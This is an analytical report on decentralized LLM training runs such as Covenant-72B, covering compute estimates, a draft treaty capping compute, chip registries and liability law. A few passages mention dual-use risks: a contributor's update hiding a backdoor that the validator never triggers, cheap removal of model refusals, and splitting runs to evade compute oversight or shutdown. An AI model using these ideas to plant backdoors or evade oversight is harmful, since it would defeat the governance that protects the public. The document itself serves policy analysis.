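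Since anyone could join, the organisers needed a way to reject useless or malicious work. A program called Gauntlet tested a sample of the updates by applying each one to the model and checking whether the model then predicted small batches of text better. It also assigned each peer specific training data. If a peer's update helped more on random text than on the assigned text, Gauntlet gave it a negative score, because the peer had probably copied someone else's work. Gauntlet scaled each accepted update so that one large update could not dominate the average.

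The scores determined which updates entered the model and who earned rewards through Bittensor, a blockchain network with its own cryptocurrency. These checks should catch lazy contributors, but they offer less protection against a careful saboteur. An update could improve ordinary predictions while teaching the model a hidden behaviour that the test batches never trigger.

Anyone could join the run, but it still relied partly on central services. Peers exchanged updates through storage run by Cloudflare, an American company. The Covenant team also chose the training data and changed the training settings when progress slowed, so a court looking for someone responsible could start with the team rather than the 70 anonymous accounts.

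### How much time the peers spent computing

In each round, peers trained for 30 steps (20 minutes) and then exchanged updates. Lidin and colleagues report that the exchange took 70 seconds on average, which would mean the processors were computing 94.5 per cent of the time.

The connection speeds in the paper do not fit this result. The assumed limits are 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads. Uploading 2 GB at that speed takes about 145 seconds. A peer must then download updates from up to 19 others, about 38 GB in all, which takes ten minutes. At those speeds the processors would compute for only a little over 60 per cent of the time. The reported 70 seconds would be closer to the expected time if the limits were in megabytes per second, which would make the connections eight times faster. In that case Covenant-72B would still be an impressive demonstration, but it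 would have used connections much faster than most homes have.

### How the model compares

Covenant-72B trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. The 6ND formula gives:

6 × (72.7 × 10^9) × (1.1 × 10^12) ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP

At the H100 price and speed assumed earlier, that much compute would cost about $670,000.

Lidin and colleagues compare Covenant-72B with two models trained in ordinary data centres, Meta's Llama 2 70B and LLM360's K2 (unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi models), and with INTELLECT-1, which Prime Intellect trained earlier over the internet. The compute figures below come from the 6ND formula, and the scores are percentages of correct answers without examples in the prompt.

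| | Covenant-72B | LLM360 K2 | Llama 2 70B | INTELLECT-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 72.7 billion | 65 billion | 70 billion | 10 billion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 4.8 × 10^23 | 5.5 × 10^23 | 8.4 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^22 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 | 32.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 | 44.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 | 70.3 |
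| WinoGrande (resolving ambiguous pronouns) | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 | 63.3 |

Covenant-72B is roughly level with K2 and slightly behind Llama 2 on most of these tests, despite using a little over half of Llama 2's compute. However, the models were trained on different data. Covenant's MMLU score was 62.5, below both, until a final stage of training on higher-quality text and instructions raised it to 67.1. The comparison therefore cannot separate the harm of training over the internet from the benefit of newer data. Sarfi and colleagues ran a cleaner test with 2-billion-parameter models and 16 peers. SparseLoCo's loss was 2.36, slightly higher than the 2.34 from ordinary training, but these models were much smaller than Covenant-72B.

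Covenant-72B matched Llama 2, which came out three years earlier, in 2023. DeepSeek-V3 used about seven times as much compute as Covenant-72B and is far more capable.

### Other runs

Only approved contributors could help train INTELLECT-1, which Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024) presents as the first globally trained model of its size. They supplied at most 112 H100s at 14 sites. These processors spent about 82 per cent of the time computing, even though they synchronised less often than the peers training Covenant-72B.

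INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B both required every peer to hold a full copy of the model. Training usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, for the weights, their gradients and the running averages that guide each step. Covenant-72B would therefore need about 1,160 GB, which fits within the around 1,440 GB on a server with eight B200s. A model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would need more than 10,000 GB, so each peer would need a small cluster.

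Some developers avoid this limit by splitting the model. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 2-billion-parameter model on 16 separate processors with only 48 GB of memory each. The company Pluralis gives each machine a few layers of the model, so consumer graphics cards can take part. The machines must then exchange intermediate results constantly instead of once per round. In Snewin's example in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, sending one short text through 32 layers on different machines would take about three minutes at 100 megabits per second. Pluralis shrinks these results a hundredfold by restricting what each layer can pass on.

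Snewin describes an earlier run with 1,700 consumer graphics cards in which machines dropped out so often that some could average their work with only a tenth of their peers. The run's only check for dishonest contributors was a weak one that verified the software they were running.

Pluralis reports in *What is Agora?* that it trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 531.8 billion tokens in May 2026. The formula gives only 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP for this run, about a twentieth of Covenant's total. Yet Fair Observer's *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an opinion article that dates the run to June, presents it as evidence that decentralized networks are becoming serious competitors to the United States and China. Pluralis's 13-billion-parameter model of September 2026 used even less compute, because the company trained it on only 62.4 billion tokens as a test of new software.

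The parameter count of Orion-100B, from the company Macrocosmos, is even less informative. The cryptocurrency outlet TAO Daily reports in *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* that the run processed about 9,000 tokens per second and stopped after two days because of its cost. By then the model had trained on 1.1 billion tokens. Training it on a trillion at that speed would take three and a half years. The run showed that a model with about 100 billion parameters can be trained this way, but it did not produce a useful one.

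CrowdGPT, a community project, also asks participants to contribute their own computers. Its pseudonymous developer, Vxtzq (2026), has released a first model under a licence that lets anyone use and alter it. Publishing weights doesn't require a company or investors, although the release is little evidence of how capable the model is.

### The distance to the frontier

Covenant-72B's training compute was about one-twentieth of the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold and about one two-hundredth of the American states' threshold. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest decentralized runs had used about one-thousandth of the compute used to train the largest models, such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B is within the range that estimate covered.

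Epoch calculates that decentralized runs have grown about twentyfold each year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both rates continued, decentralized training would catch up in about five and a half years. But Covenant-72B used only eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, whose report appeared 15 months earlier, which implies growth of about fivefold a year. Two runs do not establish a trend, but these suggest that the gap is not closing. The twentyfold rate also starts from very small experiments, which are easier to enlarge than a run that already costs hundreds of thousands of dollars.

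Epoch may also have overestimated the speed of Covenant's network. It gives 9 × 10^17 operations per second, about 300 times less than a leading data centre. According to the Covenant paper, an average of 16.9 peers contributed to each round, and each trained on about 11.8 million tokens. A round took about 1,270 seconds, so the useful speed was:

6 × (72.7 × 10^9) × (16.9 × 11.8 × 10^6) / 1,270 ≈ 7 × 10^16 FLOP per second

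That is more than 4,000 times slower than the data centre. Epoch's figure might include rejected work or the processors' maximum speed.

Still, the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP is not far away. About 290 servers could reach it in 100 days if each worked as fast as Covenant's peers did. Many companies and cloud providers own that many. But Covenant's method would not scale up without changes, because every peer downloads every other peer's update. With 290 peers, each would download nearly 580 GB per round, which takes two and a half hours at 500 megabits per second. The organisers would have to combine updates before distributing them.

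### Where more compute might come from

Epoch AI uses two earlier networks to estimate how large decentralized training could become. Folding@home, a volunteer network that simulates proteins for medical research, reached 2.4 × 10^18 operations per second at its peak. A 100-day training run at that speed would use about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the EU threshold. Bitcoin miners own equipment worth about $30 billion, and AI hardware worth that much could support a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch concludes that decentralized networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000 but probably will not reach the frontier this decade.

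The lower estimate rests on optimistic assumptions about volunteers. Folding@home could give each computer a separate calculation and wait for the answer, while computers training one model must keep exchanging updates. Many Folding@home volunteers' computers would also have too little memory. The Bitcoin comparison avoids these problems only if people bought suitable hardware, because mining chips cannot train a language model.

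The supply of processors is less of an obstacle than it appears. Epoch counts the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s in the world, and the largest data centre has less than 2 per cent of them. Some of the rest are idle, but their owners can often rent them out, so a decentralized project has to outbid other renters or attract contributors who care about open AI.

Cost is therefore probably the strongest limit. At the prices used above, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about a thousand times Covenant's, would cost around $700 million, not counting efficiency lost to slow connections. Fair Observer argues that contributors could earn a direct return on the models they help train, but if the weights are free to download, customers can use a model without paying them. A rising cryptocurrency price could fund a large run for a while, as it has funded Bitcoin mining, but the run could end halfway if the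 price fell.

### Reinforcement learning with downloaded weights

A decentralized group can download an open-weight model instead of training one from scratch, then improve it through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training makes its more successful answers more likely. Generating the answers takes much of the computation, and contributors can do it separately. They send back text, which is tiny compared with a gradient, and can keep working with a slightly outdated copy of the model while a new one downloads.

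Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2* (2025) reports such a run, open to anyone with suitable hardware, on a 32-billion-parameter model. According to Epoch AI, the run used more than 800 machines and started from QwQ-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The machines producing answers used four times as much compute as those updating the weights. Prime Intellect trained the larger successor, INTELLECT-3, centrally, so even a company that favors decentralized training did not always find it the best choice.

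A decentralized group that starts with a strong open-weight model benefits from the compute its publisher has already used, so the thousandfold gap in training compute is a poor guide to how capable the group's model could be. Contributors still need enough memory to run the model. QwQ-32B takes about 64 GB at two bytes per parameter and fits on one H100, while Kimi K3 needs at least 20 H100s. A network of hobbyists could therefore improve a small open-weight model, but improving the strongest ones would take contributors with several data-centre servers each.

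## A proposed treaty that caps training compute and registers chips

Covenant-72B used too little compute for the EU's systemic-risk rules or any American state law to apply, but the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 would easily cover it. The draft caps the size of training runs and requires governments to register almost every sizeable group of AI chips, which makes it the strictest detailed proposal for compute-based coverage. It also restricts research. No government has adopted it, and Scher and colleagues accept that the political will does not yet exist.

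### Limits on training runs

The draft has three compute limits:

- It bans training a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- It bans further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 FLOP.
- It requires advance approval and monitoring for any run above 10^22 FLOP.

Smaller training runs would need no permission. A technical body would administer the treaty and could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. The United States and China would initially make up the governing council, and either country could veto the technical body's decisions.

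The limits apply whatever the developer's revenue or purpose. Ai2's OLMo 2 32B, trained with 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, would have slightly exceeded the cap, and the Swiss universities' Apertus 70B used about six times the permitted compute. These developers have almost no duties under American state law, but the treaty would have stopped both projects. Scher and colleagues set the cap low because nobody can predict how much compute produces a dangerous model, and because better methods will make models trained with the same compute more capable by the time a treaty takes effect.

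A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to show the technical body its code and training data, and could use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors would then have to approve the run in writing at the training facility, so officials from either country could block a run by a university in the other. Covenant-72B used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP and Pluralis's 8-billion-parameter model used 2.6 × 10^22, so both would have needed approval. Neither could easily have obtained it, because a decentralized run has no single facility for inspectors to visit, so in practice the draft probably bans decentralized training above 10^22 FLOP.

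### Which chips governments would register

To enforce these limits, governments need to know who has enough processors to break them. The draft covers any group of AI chips that is faster than 16 H100s or has more memory than their combined 1,280 GB. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would own a covered cluster. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, 16 H100s would take a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24.

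Chips count as one group if they are in the same place, have very fast connections, or work together on the same task over a network. The last condition matters most for decentralized training. Pluralis's earlier run with 1,700 consumer graphics cards would almost certainly count as a covered cluster, even though each card is far below the limit. Covenant's contributors would have been covered individually. Each needed at least eight B200s, which perform about 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second apiece, compared with 0.989 × 10^15 for an H100:

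8 × 2.25 / 0.989 ≈ 18 H100s

Their 1,440 GB of memory is also over the limit.

The treaty would require covered chips to be in declared facilities under continuous monitoring. Large data centres could stay where they are, but owners of clusters below about 1,000 H100s would generally have to move them to a shared facility and use them remotely. The treaty text gives governments 120 days to find and move every covered cluster. An appendix allows two years for clusters of 16 to 100 H100s, which seems more realistic, but governments would then reach the smallest developers last.

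### Models that are already public

By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and had published the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues don't think governments could stop people from using these models, so the draft only limits how much anyone may train them further. For Llama 3.1 405B, the limit of 10^23 FLOP allows:

10^23 / (6 × 405 × 10^9) ≈ 4.1 × 10^10 tokens

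For Meta's model, the limit allows about 41 billion tokens, less than 0.3 per cent of what Meta used for the original training. For DeepSeek-V3, which has far fewer active parameters, it allows about 450 billion. Either amount is enough to adapt a model to a new subject or language, but too little to rebuild it.

The limit would not protect a model's safeguards, because removing its refusals takes so little compute that a user could do it without reaching the level at which monitoring starts. The draft also applies the limit to each training run without saying how to count a series of smaller runs, whereas the European Commission adds up all the compute a provider uses to train a model.

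These gaps matter less for the draft's main purpose, preventing superintelligence. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough for running them to advance research toward superintelligence much. If a published model could do so, they would also want controls on running models, which would be more invasive and harder to verify. The draft has no separate ban on releasing weights, so its approach works best if governments adopt it before anyone publishes such a model.

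### Why small sites are hard to supervise

A data centre with 100,000 H100s needs as much electricity as a small city and is visible in satellite images. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find clusters of 10,000. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find. These detection limits matter more because low-communication training weakens the assumption that training a strong model requires one large cluster.

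In his 2024 essay *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball argued that requiring data centres to identify customers who use more than a set amount of compute also shows developers how much they can use at each one without an identity check. He was unsure whether a training run could span data centres with different owners. The INTELLECT-1 training run soon did so with a small model.

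Kryś and colleagues use the term "compute structuring" for splitting a training run to avoid oversight, and they think low-communication methods make it much more feasible. They add that dispersed training could make a dangerous model harder to shut down, especially as developers are working on ways to run models across independent machines. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) concludes from a simulation that runs spread over small sites could exceed every existing and proposed compute threshold, although nobody is known to have trained a model that large this way.

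The draft already forbids such runs because it counts chips that work together as one cluster, wherever they are. But it lacks a reliable way to detect that chips are working together.

### Chip registries

A registry would identify each advanced chip and record its owners from manufacture to destruction. Chipmakers, dealers and owners would have to report sales and transfers. Training across many sites is less efficient than training in one place, so it needs more chips in total. A registry that covered most chips would make it harder to collect them unnoticed.

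The draft treaty's chip register is weaker than this. It lists the chips in covered clusters, with updates every 90 days and two weeks' notice of any move. For chips outside those clusters, governments need only make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales. Rahman would track the chips themselves, which better addresses the problem of small sites.

A registry alone would mean some paperwork for lawful owners when they buy or sell chips. The draft's rule about moving clusters would burden them much more. Ball wrote that most universities had at best a few hundred processors, shared among all their faculty, so a typical university would lose its own machine room. Researchers already rent computers remotely, but a hospital laboratory might have good reasons to keep patient data on site.

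*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates registries as feasible in the near term, meaning that they need engineering work but no new science. Customs records can already reveal suspicious trade in chips. Finding chips sold before a registry opens is harder. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, and the owners of those chips are unlikely to register them voluntarily.

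### Location checks

A chip can also help to prove where it is. A trusted server sends it a random message, the chip signs the message with a secret key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometres away:

(300,000 km/s × 0.01 s) / 2 = 1,500 km

Several servers can narrow the area where a chip could be. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. The chipmaker would have to supply the software, and owners would have to install it and keep their chips connected. This would be a small burden for most companies but a serious one for a laboratory that keeps its computers off the internet for security.

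Rahman argues that if most chips had location checks, authorities could track down the sites of a dispersed run. This seems too optimistic, because ordinary network delays make the checks imprecise. They can show that a chip has left the country more easily than they can identify the building it is in, so they would help most against smuggling. If many chips stopped responding, that would also be a useful warning, though some owners would have innocent explanations.

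Ansari considers software checks feasible in the near term because the H100 already has a secure component that could run them. Scher and colleagues point out that existing chips lack the tracking software and that owners could decline to update them. Stronger mechanisms, such as a tamper-resistant counter of a chip's operations, would take longer. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years to put them into wide use, or five and a half to eight years in total.

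### Memory limits for unregistered clusters

Chips of the same speed can have different amounts of memory, and memory largely determines how big a model a site can train. A registration rule based on speed alone could therefore leave out sites that can hold very large models. Rahman criticises the draft for this and recommends a memory limit of 1,280 GB, which the draft's definition of a covered cluster now includes.

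Small sites can still train together under a memory limit, but they must use a smaller model or divide a larger one between sites, which slows training and requires more sites. More sites mean more purchases and staff, which makes other measures more effective.

Owners would have to declare their clusters, and dealers could help check these declarations. Rahman expects little burden on lawful users because workstations and standard servers with 640 GB are well below the limit. Servers with eight H100s are well below it, but those with eight B200s already exceed it. A university department that bought just one of the latter would have to register it and, under the draft, probably move it to a monitored facility. Unless the technical body raised the limit, the rule would cover more ordinary research equipment with each generation of chips.

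No law discussed so far uses such a limit. The American chip rule of November 2026 measures a data centre's processing performance but not its memory.

### Identifying cloud customers

A developer that rents processors needs a cloud company's cooperation. Cloud companies could check who owns a customer, who runs it and what it wants the computing for, much as banks must establish who their customers are. Ansari describes one proposal in which the cloud company would add up each customer's processor-hours and raise an alert as the total neared a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data.

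Cloud companies already keep most of the necessary records because they use them for billing. But each sees only its own customers, so detecting a training run split among providers would require competitors to share information, preferably across borders. Lawful customers would lose some privacy, and large ones might wait longer for access. A threshold could exempt most small users from the checks.

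Software that recognises AI training from a job's power use and network traffic could help. Ansari reports 95 per cent accuracy in tests, but only where users were not trying to avoid detection, and accuracy falls when a run spans several providers. Even if the software misjudged only 5 per cent of a company's 10,000 jobs unrelated to AI, staff would have to investigate 500 false alarms.

The United States has taken only limited steps toward requiring customer checks. Ball's essay shows that by late 2024 the Commerce Department had only proposed a rule on them, although Ansari writes that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI imposed them on cloud companies with foreign customers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's version was part of SB 1047, which was vetoed. The November 2026 chip rule covers large customers based in China and other embargoed countries,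 so it is not a general identification requirement.

### Inspections

Under the draft, inspectors could stay at registered facilities to confirm that the chips are running existing models or training permitted ones. The technical body could also restrict the connections between chips, because training normally needs much faster links than running a finished model. Restricting connections is a weaker safeguard against training methods that need little communication between chips.

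The draft allows challenge inspections of undeclared sites. The host country would have to admit a team within 24 hours, but no country would have to accept more than 20 inspections a year. Finding one site of a dispersed training run could produce evidence about the others, but if the first few inspections found nothing, the remaining ones would not cover many more sites.

A more serious weakness is that the governing council must approve each inspection by consensus. Since the United States and China would both sit on the council, either could block a visit to its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues used as their model, lets an inspection proceed unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it. The draft would be much stronger if it copied that rule.

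Inspections need no new technology, and Ansari rates them as ready to use. Rahman cites the visits that the United States and Russia made to each other's nuclear sites. Their treaty allowed up to 18 visits a year, but these stopped in 2020. Both the host government and the site's owner have to cooperate. A lawful company that admits inspectors risks exposing trade secrets and customers' data, and the police would normally need a warrant to inspect a private home.

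### Whistleblowers

A dispersed training run needs people to buy, install and repair equipment in many places, and any of them might report it. The draft treaty would protect these people from retaliation, void confidentiality agreements that stop them from speaking, and offer asylum to them and their families. Scher and colleagues mention payment as an option, but worry that governments would see it as bribing their citizens to defect.

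Rahman favours rewards modelled on those of the American securities regulator, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalty. Rewards place almost no burden on lawful users, apart from the occasional false accusation, and work with chips already in use. But they require a government able to collect the penalty and protect the informant.

California and Illinois protect employees who report dangers at frontier developers, but neither state's law rewards people for revealing an illegal training run. According to Rahman, the Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay people who report violations of chip export controls. Those payments would cover reports of smuggled chips, but not of a training run that used lawfully purchased ones.

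### Whether this means controlling all computing

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance at Georgia Tech, makes a more basic objection. He regards AI as one use of a worldwide system of computers, networks, software and data, so governing AI in general would require controlling all computing. A government that tried would interfere with a vast number of harmless activities and would probably still fail.

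The usual reply is that training a strong model takes specialised chips, which very few companies can make. Scher and colleagues note that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips and that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies dominate production of fast memory. Governments could watch these suppliers without tracking every laptop. China is building its own supply chain, but that also consists of a few large factories.

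This is a good answer for the largest training runs today, but a weaker one for smaller runs and for the future. Pluralis has already trained a model on consumer graphics cards, which makers sell in large numbers for games. And if the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold each year, the limit of 16 H100s would have to fall equally fast to keep covering the same models. After three years it would be:

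16 / 3^3 ≈ 0.6 H100s

At that point governments would have to register individual chips, and soon afterwards ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try, which is one reason they want to restrict research into more efficient training. Their treaty therefore avoids Mueller's problem only if the research restrictions work. Without them, chip controls would allow some years to prepare defences.

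Ball also doubts that governments can control AI, but for a different reason. He expects strict controls to drive development underground, as drug laws did with the drug trade, and leave governments with less influence than they have now. Some developers would probably go underground. But a hidden project is slower and more expensive, cannot advertise for staff and has trouble selling its product, so most companies would have little reason to start one.

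### Volunteers, companies and governments

A volunteer network has to recruit strangers, so authorities can usually learn of it from its website. Identifying the members is harder, especially if they join anonymously. Registries and memory limits would not reveal someone with a single graphics card, and cloud checks would not affect people who use their own machines. Searching thousands of homes would be out of proportion to the danger of most such projects. It would be easier to act against the organisers and the companies that host their files, such as Cloudflare, which hosted Covenant's. Many volunteers would also leave once taking part became illegal, because few people would risk prosecution for a hobby.

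A network of small contributors would struggle to reach the cap on new models anyway. To reach it, Pluralis would have needed nearly 40 times the compute it used for its 8-billion-parameter model. Covenant reached about half the cap, but with data-centre servers that the draft would require their owners to register.

A well-funded company can buy enough hardware and doesn't need to recruit in public, but it needs suppliers, premises and employees, and it leaves financial records that investigators can examine. Rahman rates whistleblower programmes and chip registries with location checks as highly effective against non-state evaders. That rating is plausible for a company in a country with independent courts and an active press, but less so where officials protect the company.

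Rahman lowers the rating of registries to medium and of whistleblower programmes to low when a government runs the secret project. A state can falsify its own records, threaten its staff and perhaps make its own chips. In this case the draft treaty relies on other countries' intelligence agencies. It would deny chips to countries that refuse to join, and it permits sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes against anyone trying to build superintelligence. These threats might deter a small country, but neither the United States nor China could use force against the other without risking a major war.

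## Who is liable when anonymous contributors train a model together

Governments would use chip registries and inspections to find an illegal training run before it ends. But they may miss the run, or the run may be legal, and someone may later use the model to cause serious harm. The victims know whom to sue if one company trained the model, but if strangers pooled their servers, the victims have to work out who was responsible and find those people, who may be unable to pay damages.

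### Who did what in the Covenant run

The Covenant-72B run involved at least seven roles.

| Role | Power over the run | Reward | Could a court find them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator (Covenant AI) | Chose the data and settings, and released the model | Bittensor tokens | Yes, a company with a known founder |
| Authors of the training software | None over how others use the code | Reputation, sometimes tokens | Usually, from papers and code |
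| Validator, which scored the updates | Decided whose work entered the model | Tokens | Perhaps, through the account that ran it |
| Hardware contributors (at least 70 accounts) | Only over their own updates | Tokens | Sometimes, through their suppliers |
| Token holders | Disputed | A higher token price | Mainly the large investors |
| Hosts (Cloudflare and Hugging Face) | Could delete files or close accounts | Fees and traffic | Yes |
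| Businesses that later deploy the model | None over training | Sales | Usually |

The contributors may be traceable even though they are anonymous. Lidin and colleagues explain that each one kept its updates in its own Cloudflare storage account and let the others read them. Cloudflare presumably has billing details for these accounts, as does any cloud company that rented servers to the contributors. An American plaintiff can sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask a judge to order these companies to identify their customer. But the customer may turn out to be a foreign shell company, and blockchain accounts can change owners during a training run.

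It is harder to say who controlled Bittensor, the blockchain network that paid the contributors. When Covenant AI left the network in April 2026, its founder, Sam Dare, claimed that Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves still held authority over it, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Unchained's *Covenant AI calls Bittensor decentralization theatre, exits network as TAO falls 15%* adds that Dare accused Steeves of cutting off the new tokens that were the team's income. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* reports that Steeves said he had no power to do this. If Dare is right, Steeves had a way to end a training run, since few people would keep supplying expensive servers unpaid. A court would want to know who could change the software and the payments, even if the network was described as decentralized.

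### The EU rule for consortia

Under the Commission's guidelines on the EU AI Act, the provider in a joint project is typically the coordinator or the consortium itself, depending on the facts and the contracts, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

Covenant AI fits this rule easily, even without a contract with each contributor, because it coordinated the run and published the model under its own name. Its model is far too small for the systemic-risk duties and has an open-source Apache licence, so in Europe Covenant AI would need little more than a copyright policy and a summary of the training data.

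The rule is hard to apply to a group that has neither a coordinator nor a contract. Suppose forty strangers run the same software and one of them posts the finished weights from a new account. They have no agreement about who acts for the group, and the person who posted the file may have done little of the training. The Act's definition of a provider includes any "other body", which might cover an informal group. But a group with no bank account cannot pay a fine, and national law would determine whether its members must pay instead. The European Commission also acknowledges that its guidelines are not legally binding.

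Being the provider does not alone make anyone liable to victims, who receive nothing from the Act's fines. They would have to seek compensation under national law or the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, the maker of defective software must compensate people it injures even if the maker was not careless. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so it would not cover a hobby project but might cover a company that earned tokens from a training run.

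### When members of a group become partners

American courts have already ruled on whether a group that claims to have no owner can be sued. The cases concern decentralized autonomous organisations (DAOs), in which holders of a cryptocurrency token vote on what shared software should do.

In 2021 the founders of a trading platform transferred control of it from their company to a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), later named Ooki DAO. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) alleged that they did this to escape regulation. It sued the DAO in 2022, and nobody appeared for the defense. In his *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2023), Judge William Orrick treated Ooki DAO as an unincorporated association, which counts as a "person" under the commodities statute. He reasoned that token holders controlled the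 platform because they could vote to change its code, suspend trading and direct its funds. He imposed a penalty of $643,542, or $214,514 for each of three violations.

The case is a weak precedent because Orrick had to take the CFTC's allegations as true. He also ordered the association, not individual voters, to pay the penalty. According to Ifrah Law's *CFTC wins suit against DAO with potential broad implications for DAO ecosystem*, the CFTC argued that people join such an association when they vote their tokens. On that theory, a Covenant contributor did not join one just by sending in updates.

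Investors fought harder in *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), a case in the same federal court. Andrew Samuels lost money on tokens issued by Lido, a service that pools customers' cryptocurrency and keeps a share of the earnings. He sued the DAO and four investment firms. Under California law, two or more people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership, even if they don't intend to. A company supporting Lido argued that Lido was only software. Judge Vince Chhabria rejected this because Samuels had alleged that Lido held votes, kept a treasury and employed more than 70 people.

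The claim against each firm depended on whether it had meaningfully participated in running the business. Chhabria kept Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly in the case because each had reportedly advised on Lido's governance or announced that it would take part. He dismissed Robot Ventures, which allegedly did little except buy tokens. Partners are jointly and severally liable, so a claimant can collect the whole debt from any one of them, and that partner can then seek contributions from the others. Chhabria decided only that the lawsuit could continue and left open whether the partnership included just the founders or everyone who had ever voted.

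Samuels sued over a bad investment, which is quite different from the harm a dangerous model might do. *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, which Chhabria cites, is a closer case. In it, a California judge let customers sue alleged members of the DAO behind the Ooki platform for the DAO's negligence.

The partnership test sorts participants in a training run fairly sensibly. A validator or large token holder that helps steer the project and shares its income could be a partner of the coordinator. A contributor that receives tokens for computing looks more like a supplier, and California does not presume that someone is a partner if their share of the profits is payment for services. A volunteer on a hobby project such as CrowdGPT is not in business for profit. California also protects members of a nonprofit association from its debts, although they remain liable for their own carelessness. But the test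 gives influential people a reason to keep their influence out of the public record.

### Liability for writing the software

In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Supreme Court unanimously held that a company that distributes a tool and promotes its use for infringement is liable for its users' resulting infringement. The case involved two companies whose free programs let people copy files, mostly copyrighted music and films, directly from one another's computers. The companies could not see individual exchanges, and the programs also had lawful uses. But the Court found evidence that the companies promoted infringement. Both had courted former users of Napster, an earlier music-sharing service, and sold more advertising as copying increased. They had also made no effort to filter files, though that alone would not have made them liable.

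Under this rule, publishing SparseLoCo, Covenant's training method, carries little legal risk because it is a general technique with many lawful uses. A group that advertised its training run as a source of help with weapons would face much greater risk. However, *Grokster* is a copyright case, and courts may not extend it to other kinds of harm. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court refused to hold social media companies liable for an Islamic State attack just because the Islamic State had used their services.

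The US government has tried to act against software directly. In 2022 the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that hide where cryptocurrency came from. Its developers had given up the ability to change some of these programs. In *Van Loon v. Treasury* (2024), the Fifth Circuit ruled that the Treasury could not sanction the unchangeable programs because they are not "property", according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court*. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

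*Van Loon* would not have protected the Covenant run. The ruling interprets a sanctions statute and concerns programs that nobody can alter. Covenant's team altered its run repeatedly, for example by extending the training schedule when fewer contributors took part than expected. A coordinator could give up this control to avoid responsibility, but would then risk wasting months of expensive computing on a fault it could not fix.

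The ruling did not end the criminal case against Roman Storm, one of Tornado Cash's founders. In August 2025 a jury convicted him of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business but could not agree on charges of money laundering and sanctions evasion. Prosecutors want to retry him on those two charges. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reports that Judge Katherine Polk Failla moved the retrial to 26 April 2027 because she had yet to rule on his request for an acquittal. The conviction carries up to five years in prison, according to the DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group that supports him.

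The group warned Failla that upholding the conviction would let the government prosecute any developer whose code others misuse. This exaggerates, because the jury convicted Storm over a business that prosecutors said he ran and profited from. The group is more persuasive about the breadth of the licensing law, since Storm says he never controlled users' money. No comparable American law makes it a crime to train a model without a licence, so the coordinator of a pooled run does not face the same charge.

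A contributor who deliberately sabotages a run might also be hard to convict of fraud. In November 2026 Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted two brothers accused of taking about $25 million from trading programs on Ethereum. UA.News' *US court acquits brothers in $25M Ethereum case* reports that they had put false values in two fields of a message, but the receiving software never checked those fields. Clarke found no material false statement and described Ethereum as an adversarial system without terms of use. Someone who hides a backdoor in an update could similarly argue that the validator checked only whether the model predicted text better. A coordinator could weaken this defence by requiring every contributor to accept written terms that forbid tampering.

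### Ten million dollars of harm

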